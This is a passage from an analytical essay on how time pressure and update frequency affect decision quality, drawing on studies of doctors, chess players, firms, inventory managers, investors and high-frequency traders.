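These percentages overstate the effect of a time limit, because they group the answers by how much time participants felt they had rather than by the limit. When an answer is hard to find, people tend to run short of time and also get it wrong, whatever the limit. The answers in the unhurried group were also slightly better before anyone searched (36% correct, compared with 31%). The researchers assigned the limits at random, so comparing the 3-minute questions with the 9-minute ones would be a fairer test. The limits were realistic. Van der Vegt and colleagues cite a review in which the average primary care consultation lasted less than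 five minutes in 18 countries with about half the world's population.

Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016), in *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?*, had 42 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) at three Saudi hospitals diagnose eight written cases. After each case, 23 randomly assigned residents read that they were behind schedule. They spent an average of 96 seconds on a case, 37% less than the 152 seconds spent by the other 19. Their accuracy score was 0.33, compared with 0.51 for the others, which means they made 37% more errors.

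The residents were not really behind schedule. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022), which later used the same method, explains that messages such as "Fast, but you are still behind schedule" appeared however quickly a resident worked. Such messages could upset or distract doctors as well as hurry them. *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure* (Alqahtani, Rotgans and Mamede, 2018) reports a second experiment, with 75 residents, in which the group under pressure again did worse. Its members also reported more stress and came up with fewer possible diagnoses. We would expect people who settle for less evidence to list fewer diagnoses, but the stress itself may also have done some harm.

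Larger experiments found no loss of accuracy. *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and Ilgen, 2015) tested 46 emergency physicians and 152 residents on written cases, giving one group less time than the other. According to a review, *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* (Mason, Locke and colleagues, 2020), the group with less time answered sooner and was about as accurate. In another experiment in the review, some of the 204 physicians worked with a countdown timer in view, while the rest were told to be thorough. The physicians told to be thorough were slower but no more accurate.

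The most recent of these experiments is too small to settle the question. Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, gave 39 emergency physicians in Philadelphia an online description of a patient with a clot in the lung. Some had 62 seconds to read it, and the rest had no limit. Time pressure had no statistically significant effect on whether they listed the clot among their three most likely diagnoses (P = 0.09). Only seven of the 39 missed it, so the experiment could have failed to detect even a substantial effect. A second case, about a lung disease that American emergency departments rarely diagnose, didn't help the comparison because only 9% of the physicians identified it. Among those who listed the clot, physicians with the time limit were more likely to put it first, although the confidence interval is extremely wide.

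The experiments that found no effect had more participants, and the two that found a clear loss of accuracy came from one research group using one method. The kind of pressure also differed. A doctor told to work quickly can skip a second reading of an easy case without losing accuracy, but one who is repeatedly told they are falling behind may cut short the hard cases as well. Alqahtani and colleagues suggest that pressure does harm only when the case is not too difficult and the doctor has an intermediate level of experience. This would make sense because an expert may recognise the disease at once, and a doctor who doesn't know the disease gains little from more time. However, the idea came from looking at the data afterwards, and Monteiro and colleagues found no effect in a sample of mostly residents.

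Written cases probably understate the harm from hurry in a real department, because they give participants all the findings. A hurried clinician can miss findings by taking a shorter history or skipping part of the examination. Participants in the literature-search study did have to find their own evidence, and some of their lower accuracy under pressure probably came from finding less of it.

### Why quick moves in chess are often good ones

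Studies of people who choose their own pace seem to show the opposite. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) analysed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 games between professional chess players. They compared each move with the choice of Stockfish 17, a chess engine much stronger than any human, and left out the first 15 moves of each game, which players often know by heart.

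In classical chess games, where each player has at least two hours, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point drop in the chance of finding the best move. In blitz, where players typically have three minutes plus two seconds per move, an extra five seconds was associated with a drop of about 5 points. Sunde and colleagues compared moves by the same player in the same game, so the result does not simply reflect stronger players being faster. Quality fell steadily from the fastest tenth of moves to the slowest, so the result does not come only from a few obvious moves.

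AlphaGalileo's press release, *Complex decisions*, is subtitled "The faster the better", but this would be bad advice for players, because they set their own pace and slowed down for hard positions. The pattern remained after Sunde and colleagues adjusted for several measures of difficulty, including how many positions the engine had to search and how far the best move was ahead of the second best. But these measures can't show how hard a position felt to the player, and Sunde and colleagues think perceived difficulty is the most likely explanation.

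A calculation with the drift-diffusion formulas shows how this can happen. Suppose a player faces equal numbers of easy positions, with a drift of 2, and hard ones, with a drift of 0.5, and the noise is 1 in both. These numbers are invented.

| Position | Unhurried (bound 1): mean time | Unhurried: correct | Hurried (bound 0.5): mean time | Hurried: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.48 | 98% | 0.19 | 88% |
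| Hard | 0.92 | 73% | 0.24 | 62% |

Hurrying the player makes both easy and hard decisions worse, and overall accuracy falls from 86% to 75%. When the player isn't hurried, the quicker decisions are better than the slower ones, but that is because most of the quick ones are easy.

Real players may also lower their standards as they think. In the versions of the model that Sunde and colleagues favour, the decider doesn't know in advance how much better one option is than another. Thinking for longer provides more information and makes a good choice more likely, but players stop early when the evidence is strong or they understand the position quickly. When players choose how long to think, their quicker moves can therefore be better on average. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) describes the same pattern in theory and finds it in data from a laboratory experiment,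 so it is not limited to chess.

The chess data also hint that being short of time lowers accuracy. Among moves that took equally long, players chose better when they had more time left on the clock. The difference was small, about 0.08 points per extra minute in classical games and 2 points in blitz. The drop in quality that accompanied long thought was also smaller when the player had plenty of time left.

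Doctors show a similar pattern. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, gave 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States written cases to diagnose without time pressure. The residents took an average of 115 seconds on the cases they got right and 129 seconds on those they got wrong. They also rated the cases they got right as less complex. The study is a good reason to doubt that quick diagnoses are generally careless, but it can't show how accurate the residents would have been under a deadline.

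### Grandmasters short of time

Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, come closer to answering that question for chess. The Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee held a blitz tournament alongside its main event in 1998 and 1999, and 20 grandmasters played in both. Vidulich and Tsang matched 104 pairs of games between the same opponents. Players had an average of three minutes per move in the main event and 7.5 seconds in the blitz games.

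| Measure | Three minutes per move | 7.5 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves that were blunders | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of a blunder, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average loss per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

A blunder here is any move the engine rated even slightly below its own choice, so many were minor. The average loss per move nearly doubled in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse. The time limits weren't randomly assigned, and some players may have taken the blitz event less seriously. But because each player faced the same opponents at both speeds, differences in skill can't explain the result. With about 4% of the usual time, the players still avoided a blunder on 73% of their moves, compared with 80% at the slower pace.

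Vidulich and Tsang also studied 11 world championship matches among seven players, from Mikhail Botvinnik to Garry Kasparov. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. The players spent more than six minutes per move on moves 11 to 20 but less than two on moves 36 to 40. Their blunder scores rose steadily between moves 21 and 40. After move 40, when they had more time, they slowed down again and blundered much less. The extra time may not explain all of this improvement, because organisers in that era often adjourned games at about this stage, which let players analyse the position overnight.

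In these matches, moves that took less than a minute generally had lower blunder scores than slower moves, as in the much larger study by Sunde and colleagues. The exception was moves 36 to 40, when players had to move fast and the blunder score for fast moves rose sharply. Fast moves were also worse when a player had five minutes or less before the limit. A player who moves quickly may therefore have seen the answer or may be short of time, and the time taken for a move doesn't show which.

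Counting mistakes without regard to their size can also mislead. Slower moves were more often blunders, but those blunders tended to be smaller. Blunders on fast moves typically lost more than a pawn. Vidulich and Tsang suggest that long thought in difficult positions may have prevented worse mistakes.

### Fast decisions in companies

Managers often cite *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) as evidence that deciding quickly improves performance. The study compared how eight microcomputer firms made major decisions, such as whether to launch a new product or form an alliance. The fast firms decided within a few months, while the slowest took a year or more. The fast firms also tended to perform better.

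Managers at the fast firms used more information than those at the slow firms and compared more alternatives. They followed current figures on sales, cash and production closely, so they already knew much of what they needed when a decision came up. They also considered several options at once instead of taking up a new one only after the last had failed. If a fast team could not agree, the chief executive or the responsible manager made the choice after hearing the others, whereas slow teams kept waiting for agreement or for an outside event to force a decision.

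These firms probably saved much of their time by waiting less and restarting the search less often, so they could decide sooner without thinking less. A board that copies only the deadline may skip the comparison of options that made the fast decisions good. Eight firms are too few to show that speed caused the better results. Successful firms may find it easier to decide quickly because they have more cash and fewer internal disputes. Eisenhardt also relied partly on managers' recollections.

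### Experts who recognise a situation

The psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model gives another reason to expect good decisions from people in a hurry. Klein developed it from studies of fire commanders and other experienced people at work. In this model, an expert sees that a situation resembles earlier ones, and a suitable action comes to mind. The expert imagines carrying it out and, if nothing seems to go wrong, does it without comparing it with alternatives. A commander who recognises the kind of fire can therefore give a sensible order within seconds.

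Some chess research supports this view. Vidulich and Tsang describe a study by Burns in which players' blitz results accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in their ratings at slower chess. Burns concluded that differences in skill come mainly from fast recognition. But this kind of correlation reflects only how players rank against each other, and that ranking would stay the same if a shorter time limit made everyone's moves worse by a similar amount.

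Vidulich and Tsang dispute the emphasis on recognition. If experts relied mainly on it, time pressure should have little effect on them, yet some of the best players in history blundered more when short of time. Vidulich and Tsang also cite an experiment by Moxley and colleagues, who gave players five minutes per position and asked them to think aloud. The players kept the first move they mentioned only 45% of the time, and the moves they finally chose were better on average, especially in difficult positions. Stronger players kept their first move in 73% of easy positions but only 22% of hard ones.

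Klein's model includes a check, in which the expert imagines how the action will unfold. Unlike a chess position, a fire also grows while the commander thinks, so an adequate order now may be better than an ideal one in five minutes. The chess results show that more thought improves an expert's choice, but not that the improvement justifies the delay.

### When a quick judgement deserves trust

Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, who was best known for research on errors of intuitive judgement. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. First, the environment must be regular enough that the cues the expert can see reliably indicate what is happening or will happen next. Second, the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

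Chess meets both conditions, and so does much of firefighting and nursing. Picking individual shares and forecasting distant political events fail the first, because the available cues predict too little even for people with decades of experience. Medicine varies by specialty. An anesthesiologist sees the effect of a dose within minutes, but an emergency doctor who sends someone home may never learn that the diagnosis was wrong. Mason and colleagues describe interviews with 21 general practitioners who worked out of hours. The doctors felt short of time in unfamiliar surroundings and reported getting little feedback to learn from.

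Experience with routine cases may not help with an unusual one. Vidulich and Tsang mention Asiana Airlines flight 214, whose pilots had about 26,000 flight hours between them but failed to recognise that their approach to the runway was outside safe limits. The aircraft crashed, and people died. Clewley and Nixon, whose analysis they cite, think training on typical events may have left the pilots poorly prepared for this one.

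Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. Staal and colleagues found that the residents they tested were somewhat more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones. But across residents, average confidence explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, so a supervisor could not have identified the best diagnosticians from their confidence.

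The two conditions help identify when a first idea is likely to be good, but more thought may still improve it. Grandmasters meet the conditions about as fully as anyone can, and they still lost nearly twice as much per move when they had to hurry. Where the conditions aren't met, people have less reliable first ideas to use when time runs out. Political leaders in an international crisis are in this position because such crises are rare and differ from one another. New users of an AI adviser are too, because they have had little chance to learn where it goes wrong.

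## More frequent updates and overreaction to noise

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition include long practice with quick, clear feedback. Faster delivery makes feedback quicker but often less clear. A shop that can get sales figures within an hour of closing will probably want them every day instead of every month, and chance affects one day's sales much more than a month's.

### Why short periods show mostly noise

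Suppose an investment returns 7% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%. Suppose also that returns follow a normal distribution and that one day's return tells you nothing about the next. Over a period of T years, the average return is 7T and the standard deviation is 16√T, which shrinks more slowly than the average as the period gets shorter. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

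7T / (16√T) = 0.44·√T

Checking four times as often halves this ratio for each check.

| How often the investor checks | Average return per period | Standard deviation | Chance of seeing a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 7% | 16% | 33% |
| Monthly | 0.58% | 4.6% | 45% |
| Daily (252 trading days) | 0.03% | 1.0% | 49% |

Someone who checks daily would see about 123 losses and 129 gains in a typical year. A single day's result hardly distinguishes this investment from one that returns nothing on average.

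The daily figures together contain everything in the yearly figure, so they can't hurt the ideal reasoner in Good's proof, who would add them up. They do harm when people react to each figure separately, and more frequent reports give people more chances to do that.

### The inventory experiments

In Georgia Tech's *Real-time Business Data Can Hurt Decision-making*, marketing researcher Nicholas Lurie predicts that many retailers would choose a daily summary of tomato soup sales over a weekly or monthly one. In *Is timely information always better?*, Lurie and Swaminathan (2009) ran four experiments on managing inventory to test whether such a choice helps.

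MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data* describes the first. Seventy-six students played retailers who had to order a perishable product before knowing the demand, which varied at random within a set range. They could not carry unsold stock forward. Some ordered every day, while others ordered every three or six days, the game's equivalent of twice or once a week. After each ordering period, all of them saw their profit and the demand for each day in that period. Each student played two games of 30 days.

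Students who ordered and received reports daily made less profit than those who did so once or twice a week, especially when demand varied widely. The daily group seemed to give too much weight to the previous day's demand. Across the four experiments, Lurie and Swaminathan found that people who received more frequent feedback focused too much on recent data and compared too few periods. They also processed the recent data more systematically, so carelessness doesn't explain their results.

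An invented example shows how this habit can cost money. A shop buys newspapers for 3 each, sells them for 12 and throws away any it doesn't sell. The table shows the shop's average daily profit when demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and when it always stays between 40 and 60.

| What the shop orders each day | Profit, demand 0 to 100 | Profit, demand 40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
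| The best fixed number (75 or 55) | 338 | 428 |
| Average demand (50) | 300 | 420 |
| Average demand in the last six days | 292 | 418 |
| Yesterday's demand | 250 | 410 |

The best order is higher than average demand because a missed sale costs the shop 9 and an unsold paper only 3. Suppose the manager always orders whatever the last report showed. If demand varies widely, the shop earns 50 a day less than it would by ordering 50 papers every day when the report covers one day, but only 8 less when it covers six, because a six-day average fluctuates less. With the narrower range of demand, copying yesterday's figure costs only 10 a day, which fits the finding that daily reports did more harm when demand was more variable.

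In the students' game, however, those who received reports more often could also change their orders more often. Some of the loss may have come from these extra opportunities, regardless of what the reports contained.

### Whether people really chase demand

Demand chasing is the habit of moving an order towards the previous period's demand. *Impulse Balance in the Newsvendor Game* quotes Schweitzer and Cachon's study, which first reported it in newsvendor experiments. Their participants usually left their orders unchanged, but when they did adjust them, they moved towards the previous demand more often than away from it.

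This kind of count can be misleading. In *Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited*, Lau and Bearden (2013) simulated orders that did not depend on previous demand, and several common measures still detected demand chasing far too often.

Suppose, for example, that orders and demand are both random numbers between 0 and 100. Take an order, the demand that follows it and the next order. The first order is equally likely to be the lowest, the middle or the highest of the three. The next order moves toward demand if the first was the lowest or the highest, and away from demand if the first was in the middle. A person who ignores demand will therefore appear to chase it two-thirds of the time.

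Lau and Bearden recommended a simpler test, checking whether orders correlate with the previous period's demand. In this example, the correlation would be zero apart from chance. In *Comment on "Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited"*, Kirshner and Moritz (2020) replied that the false positives came from autocorrelation, the relationship between values in a series and earlier ones. They recommended partial-adjustment regressions, which estimate how much of the gap between the last order and the last demand a person closes.

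This dispute is about how to detect chasing, so it doesn't affect the finding that students with daily reports earned less. But lower profits don't prove that those students chased demand. In the newspaper example with wide demand, a shop that picked its orders at random between 0 and 100 would earn 250 a day, the same as one that copied yesterday's demand. Both shops' orders vary widely and are unrelated to what customers will want next. The evidence on how participants used recent data makes chasing the more likely explanation, but some of them may just have changed their orders too much. Either way, ordering less often would have limited the profit they lost.

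### Weekly and monthly reports for repair workers

Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez (2016), in *The performance effect of feedback frequency and detail*, tested how the frequency of feedback affects people doing their normal jobs. Multiasistencia, a Spanish company that manages home repairs for insurers, worked with 800 plumbers, painters and other professionals. It asked customers to score it from 0 to 10 after each repair and called those who gave 6 or less "detractors". Professionals with few enough detractors in a month earned a bonus.

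From May to July 2013, the professionals received reports either weekly or monthly. Some reports gave only the number of detractors, while others listed the jobs that had received low scores. The researchers assigned the professionals to these four groups at random, and the professionals didn't know they were in an experiment. The company preferred frequent reports, so about 600 people received them weekly and about 200 monthly.

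About 10% of customers were detractors when professionals received monthly totals, compared with about 8% when they received monthly lists. Weekly totals and weekly lists did no better than monthly totals. Professionals with weekly lists learned about the same kind of problem sooner than those with monthly lists, but they apparently made less use of what they learned.

Weekly scores contain a lot of noise. Suppose a plumber does seven jobs a week and each has a 10% chance of producing a detractor. Even if the plumber's work never changes, 48% of weekly reports will show no detractors and the rest will seem to show a problem. Only 5% of four-week reports will show no detractors.

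Professionals with weekly reports might also have done worse because those who learned early in the month that they had lost the bonus stopped trying. The results partly support this. Among professionals who had a detractor in the first week, those with weekly reports did worse during the rest of the month than those who didn't yet know about the detractor.

However, the bonus reset each month, so a bad final week was no reason to give up on the next one. After a detractor in the last week of a month, professionals with weekly lists still did worse in the first week of the next month than those with monthly lists, even though both groups had by then received the same information about their past jobs. Casas-Arce and colleagues conclude that the weekly group gave too much weight to the latest report.

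How often professionals received reports did not affect whether they finished on time or used the company's scheduling device. They could already see how they were doing on both, so the reports gave them no new information.

Each report covered only the latest period, and anyone who wanted to compare it with earlier results had to find old emails. In Lurie and Swaminathan's experiments, the reports included past actions, but people still concentrated on recent data. A weekly report that put a three-month average at the top might work better than either version, but the trial did not test one. Monthly reports also don't suit every job. The researchers point out in Strategic Finance that workers may find it harder to learn from them when their tasks take longer or recur less often.

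### Investors who see prices more often

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, gives investors another reason to react to short-term results. *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Benartzi and Thaler, 1993) combines loss aversion with frequent checking. Under myopic loss aversion, people judge a long-term investment by its short-term results, see many losses and find it less attractive than they would if they checked less often. Benartzi and Thaler proposed this to explain why shares had outperformed bonds over the previous century by much more than ordinary caution about risk seemed to justify.

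This effect can be strong enough to make an investor reject the investment with a 7% average return. Suppose the investor feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain. Over a year, the expected gain is 10.5 percentage points (counting losing years as zero) and the expected loss is 3.5 (counting winning years as zero). Doubling the loss to 7 still leaves the investor 3.5 points ahead, so an investor who checks yearly would accept the investment. Over a month, the expected gain is 2.1 points and the expected loss is 1.6, which doubles to 3.2, so an investor who checks monthly would reject it. The break-even point is a check about every five months.

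Professional traders seem to behave this way too. Kalda, Loos and colleagues (2021), in *Smart(Phone) Investing?*, cite an experiment by Haigh and List in which professional option traders took less risk when randomly assigned to receive more frequent feedback.

Taking less risk isn't always a mistake. Risky assets tend to pay more, so someone who holds fewer of them will usually earn less but also lose less if prices fall. A person who may need the money next month has good reason to care about losses that soon. For someone investing for decades, though, how often prices are updated should make little difference to how much risk to take.

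### Online and phone trading

Frequent price updates can also encourage people to trade too much. In *Online Investors*, Barber and Odean (2002) studied 1,607 investors who switched from trading by telephone to trading online in the 1990s. They had beaten the market by more than 2% a year before switching, but lagged it by more than 3% a year afterwards.

According to The Motley Fool's *Is Online Trading Dangerous to Your Wealth?*, investors who switched to online trading had an average annual turnover (the share of the portfolio replaced in a year) of 70% before the switch. Turnover rose to an annual rate of 120% in the first month online and later settled at 96%. About a tenth of the investors accounted for most of the initial increase. *All Guts, No Glory*, which covers 16,831 customers of an internet broker between 1999 and 2002, found that higher turnover hurt performance because of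 fees, particularly for investors with small portfolios.

The investors in Barber and Odean's study chose to go online, and their companion article, *Does Online Trading Change Investor Behavior?*, reports that young men who already traded actively were more likely to switch. Some may have switched because they had just done unusually well, and their returns would probably have fallen anyway. Going online also made trading cheaper and easier. Barber and Odean conclude that overconfidence, rather than these conveniences, can explain the results. They think investors credited themselves for past success and overestimated how much they knew and controlled. The study can't isolate the effect of seeing prices more often.

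Kalda and colleagues dealt with part of the selection problem by comparing trades that the same person made in the same month on a phone and on other devices. They used records from two German banks between 2010 and 2017, covering more than 18,000 clients who had traded by phone. On their phones, investors were 8.7 percentage points more likely to buy an asset from the top tenth of performers over the past year, 6.6 points more likely to buy one from the bottom tenth, and 5.6 points more likely to buy lottery-type assets, which are cheap and volatile and have a small chance of a very large gain. In the following year, the assets they bought by phone returned less for their risk.

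Kalda and colleagues found no sign that these investors were simply saving their riskier trades for their phones. If they had been, their trades on other devices should have become safer once they started using the app, but on most measures those trades became slightly riskier. One of the banks released its app at different times for iPhones and Android phones, and a comparison based on those dates also showed no sign of such a shift.

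Phones seem to have made investors take more risk, while frequent feedback made the professional traders take less. This is probably because phones not only show prices but also let people buy on impulse wherever they are. The effect of phones was stronger after the exchanges had closed, which Kalda and colleagues think may reflect people relying more on intuition late in the day. Their study is therefore good evidence about phones but weaker evidence about the frequency of updates. They also cite research by Gargano and Rossi, which found that investors who paid more attention to their investments tended to make higher profits, so checking often doesn't necessarily lead to bad trades.

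### When frequent updates help

Frequent reports can provide more data or just divide the same data into smaller pieces. The daily reports in Lurie and Swaminathan's first experiment divided the same data, since every student saw 30 days of demand per game. In *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions*, Brokesova, Deck and Peliova instead used rapid feedback to give people much more experience. They studied a different mistake, ordering too close to average demand, as when a shop orders 50 newspapers when 75 would earn more. Earlier experiments had found that practice did little to correct it.

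Participants in an inventory experiment chose a stock level and then saw new results every few seconds. With enough experience, their ordering error shrank substantially or disappeared. *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, from the Culverhouse College of Business, explains that participants saw hundreds of outcomes instead of a few dozen, so a single lucky result was less likely to make a bad strategy look good. Seeing many results for the same order helped more than being able to try many different orders. Fast feedback may therefore be most useful when people keep a decision in place long enough to learn how well it works. A shop can't get real sales results this quickly, but it can train managers on a simulation.

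Frequent feedback can also motivate people. Casas-Arce and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier studies found it improved performance. *Go beyond (your) average* reports a field experiment in which the gains from real-time sales feedback came mainly from employees who usually performed just below average, with no significant effect on the best or worst performers. But feedback may become too frequent. Lam, DeRue and colleagues (2011) found in *The impact of feedback frequency on learning and task performance* that very frequent feedback reduced effort and performance, although this depended on how positive people felt.

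Updates are most valuable when conditions really change. Liu, Letchford and Svetunkov (2022) argue in *Naïve Newsvendor Adjustments* that even demand chasing can sometimes be useful. For example, if a competitor closes and demand rises permanently, a shop that bases its orders on recent sales will adapt sooner than one that sticks to its old average.

How strongly to react depends on how much of the variation is lasting change. Suppose average demand drifts at random and each report adds noise. Let s be the variance of the drift between reports divided by the variance of the noise in one report. Once enough reports have come in, the best forecast moves towards each new report by a fraction

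K = (√(s² + 4s) − s) / 2

of the gap between the report and the old forecast. If drift and noise are equal (s = 1), the forecast should close 62% of the gap. If the drift is only a hundredth of the noise, it should close about 10%.

The fraction of the gap that the forecast should close falls when reports become more frequent. Suppose s is 1 for reports that average six days of sales, and the shop switches to daily reports. The variance of the drift between reports falls to a sixth of its former value, and the variance of the noise in each report rises sixfold. This reduces s to about 1/36, so the forecast should close only about 15% of the gap. A manager who learned to react to weekly reports and keeps closing 62% of the gap would overreact by a factor of four.

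Software can do this calculation and notify the manager only when sales have moved by more than chance would explain, which also leaves fewer alerts to read. The shop can still collect data every day and review its orders once a week. But waiting for confirmation delays the response, and professional traders racing to act on the same news may not have time to wait.

The newspaper shop can estimate how long it would need to wait. Suppose average demand rises permanently by 20 copies a day. If demand used to vary between 40 and 60, it will now exceed 60 on most days, and the manager can respond almost at once. If it used to vary between 0 and 100, the shop needs about eight days of sales before the rise equals two standard errors, a common threshold for distinguishing a change from chance.

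## Speed races in financial markets

Trading firms pay heavily to get information first, because a trader who waits a thousandth of a second to make sure that a price has changed may lose the whole profit to a rival. Delay matters less to a shop manager, who loses a few sales by waiting eight days to make sure that demand has risen. But a trading firm can profit from speed without judging the news any better than its rivals do, and its profit may come at the expense of other investors.

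### Picking off stale quotes

Most exchanges keep an order book, which lists offers to buy and sell. A trader who posts an offer names a price and a quantity, and the offer stays in the book until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. When a new order arrives, the exchange matches it with the best price in the book and, if several offers have the same price, with the oldest. Market makers post offers both to buy and to sell, and try to earn the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. Other investors pay the spread to trade at once.

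Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, and a market maker offers to buy at £10.00 and sell at £10.01 on both. Heavy buying then drives up the price on the first exchange, where traders now bid £10.05. The market maker's offer to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01 on the second exchange has become stale. Whoever accepts it first can resell the shares on the first exchange and make £40, a trade economists call latency arbitrage. The market maker tries to cancel the offer, and loses £40 if the cancellation arrives too late.

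The decision in this race is easy, because every fast trader sees the same price and knows how to respond. The winner profits at the market maker's expense. Society benefits because the price on the second exchange becomes accurate slightly sooner than if the runner-up had won.

### Why the prize survives faster technology

Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in 2015 that firms can profit from being first because exchanges accept orders at any instant and process them one at a time. Even if several firms have identical equipment and see the same news at the same moment, the exchange must handle one firm's message first, and that firm gets the profit.

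Suppose five equally fast firms are racing, and one is the market maker with the stale offer. Each message is equally likely to arrive first, so the market maker cancels in time in one race out of five and loses £40 in the other four, an average loss of £32. If all five firms double their speed, the average loss is still £32, but each has paid for new equipment. A firm that doesn't upgrade when the others do will lose nearly every race. The faster side wins, as military theorists claim, but the five firms together gain nothing from being faster. Market makers recover their losses by charging a wider spread, which other investors pay.

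Budish and his co-authors proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and execute them together at the single price that balances supply and demand. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that orders at that price would share the available quantity in proportion to their size, regardless of when in the interval they arrived.

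In the example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel before the next auction. A rival who is 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster could exploit that lead only if the news came in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, about one time in 10,000. Even then, rivals would have to outbid one another for the shares, pushing the price towards £10.05 and leaving little profit. However, everyone has to wait for the auction, and a longer interval means a longer wait.

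Several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites research that found established exchanges don't go further because they make money by selling speed. For example, they charge for fast data feeds and for space near their computers.

Another proposal is to sell the first place in the queue. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) studies a blockchain platform where traders bid for priority instead of spending on faster technology. The winning bid goes to the platform, whereas building a chain of radio towers uses labour and materials that could have served another purpose. But the winner can still pick off stale offers, so market makers may still need a wider spread.

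### Counting races by their losers

Ordinary trading records don't show whether firms raced to make a trade. If five firms try to accept the same offer, the record contains only the successful trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) identifies races using the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including notices that an order or cancellation had failed. Britain's financial regulator obtained the data, which covered 2.2 billion messages about shares in 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

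The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to accept or cancel offers for the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. They excluded cases in which everyone was trying to cancel.

Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races per day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, in which light travels no more than 3 kilometres. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's, but the exchange processed it first because of small random delays in its computers.

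These races made up about 22% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of them the winner's trade would have shown a loss one second later. Unlike investors who overreact to frequent price updates, these firms are usually right about which way the price will move, at least over the next second.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that speed races cost 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 42p for every £10,000 traded. They estimate that eliminating races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that racing traders compete for about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. In their view, the charge is too small for ordinary households to worry about, but it matters to large investors.

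The first of these figures is the most reliable. The 17% comes from comparing losses in races with the average spread, on the assumption that market makers would pass on the full saving. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange, and the researchers' estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. When they allowed up to 3 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) between messages, the share of trading in races doubled to 44%. Budish also helped devise the batch auctions that these numbers support.

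Similar races may be common in Chicago. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports futures orders arriving there within microseconds of one another and gives races as the leading explanation. The exchange's public data can't confirm this explanation because they leave out failed orders.

### What other investors gain from fast trading

Faster information can make trading cheaper for everyone when it helps market makers keep their offers up to date. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) studied a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange. Market makers called specialists had been updating the best displayed prices by hand, and the exchange replaced this manual work with software that updated the prices whenever the order book changed. The exchange introduced the software for different shares at different times, so the researchers could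 separate its effect from general trends.

Spreads on large companies' shares narrowed, and market makers lost less to better-informed traders. The study found no significant effect for smaller companies, though it may have lacked the statistical power to detect one. Market makers' revenues also rose, so investors did not get all the benefit. Hendershott and colleagues suggest that the best trading programs may have faced little competition at first.

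This is good evidence for replacing manual updates with automatic ones, but weak evidence for cutting reaction times from 20 microseconds to 10. Aquilina and colleagues note that trading costs fell mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds.

Fast traders also help to correct prices. In *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2013), Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan studied 26 high-frequency trading firms, which trade very often and hold shares only briefly, in 120 stocks on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009. They separated lasting price changes, which reflect news, from temporary ones, as when a large sale briefly pushes the price too low. On balance, the firms traded in the direction of the lasting changes and against the temporary ones, even on the most volatile days. According to an abstract from Imperial College London, high-frequency traders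 account for 60–80% of price discovery, the process of getting information into prices, mostly through the offers they post rather than those they accept.

The social value of getting accurate prices sooner is hard to judge. Brogaard and colleagues found that fast trading firms could predict price changes only 3 to 4 seconds ahead. A company deciding whether to build a factory gains nothing from an accurate share price three seconds earlier. Someone who trades during those seconds may get a fairer price, but the fast firm may also profit at their expense.

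The study also can't show what prices would have been without these firms. Brogaard and colleagues cite research by Malinova, Park and Riordan that comes closer. When an exchange changed its fees for messages, high-frequency traders became much less active, and spreads and trading costs for small investors rose. A rule that simply drives fast traders away could therefore make trading more expensive.

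### Rain between Chicago and New York

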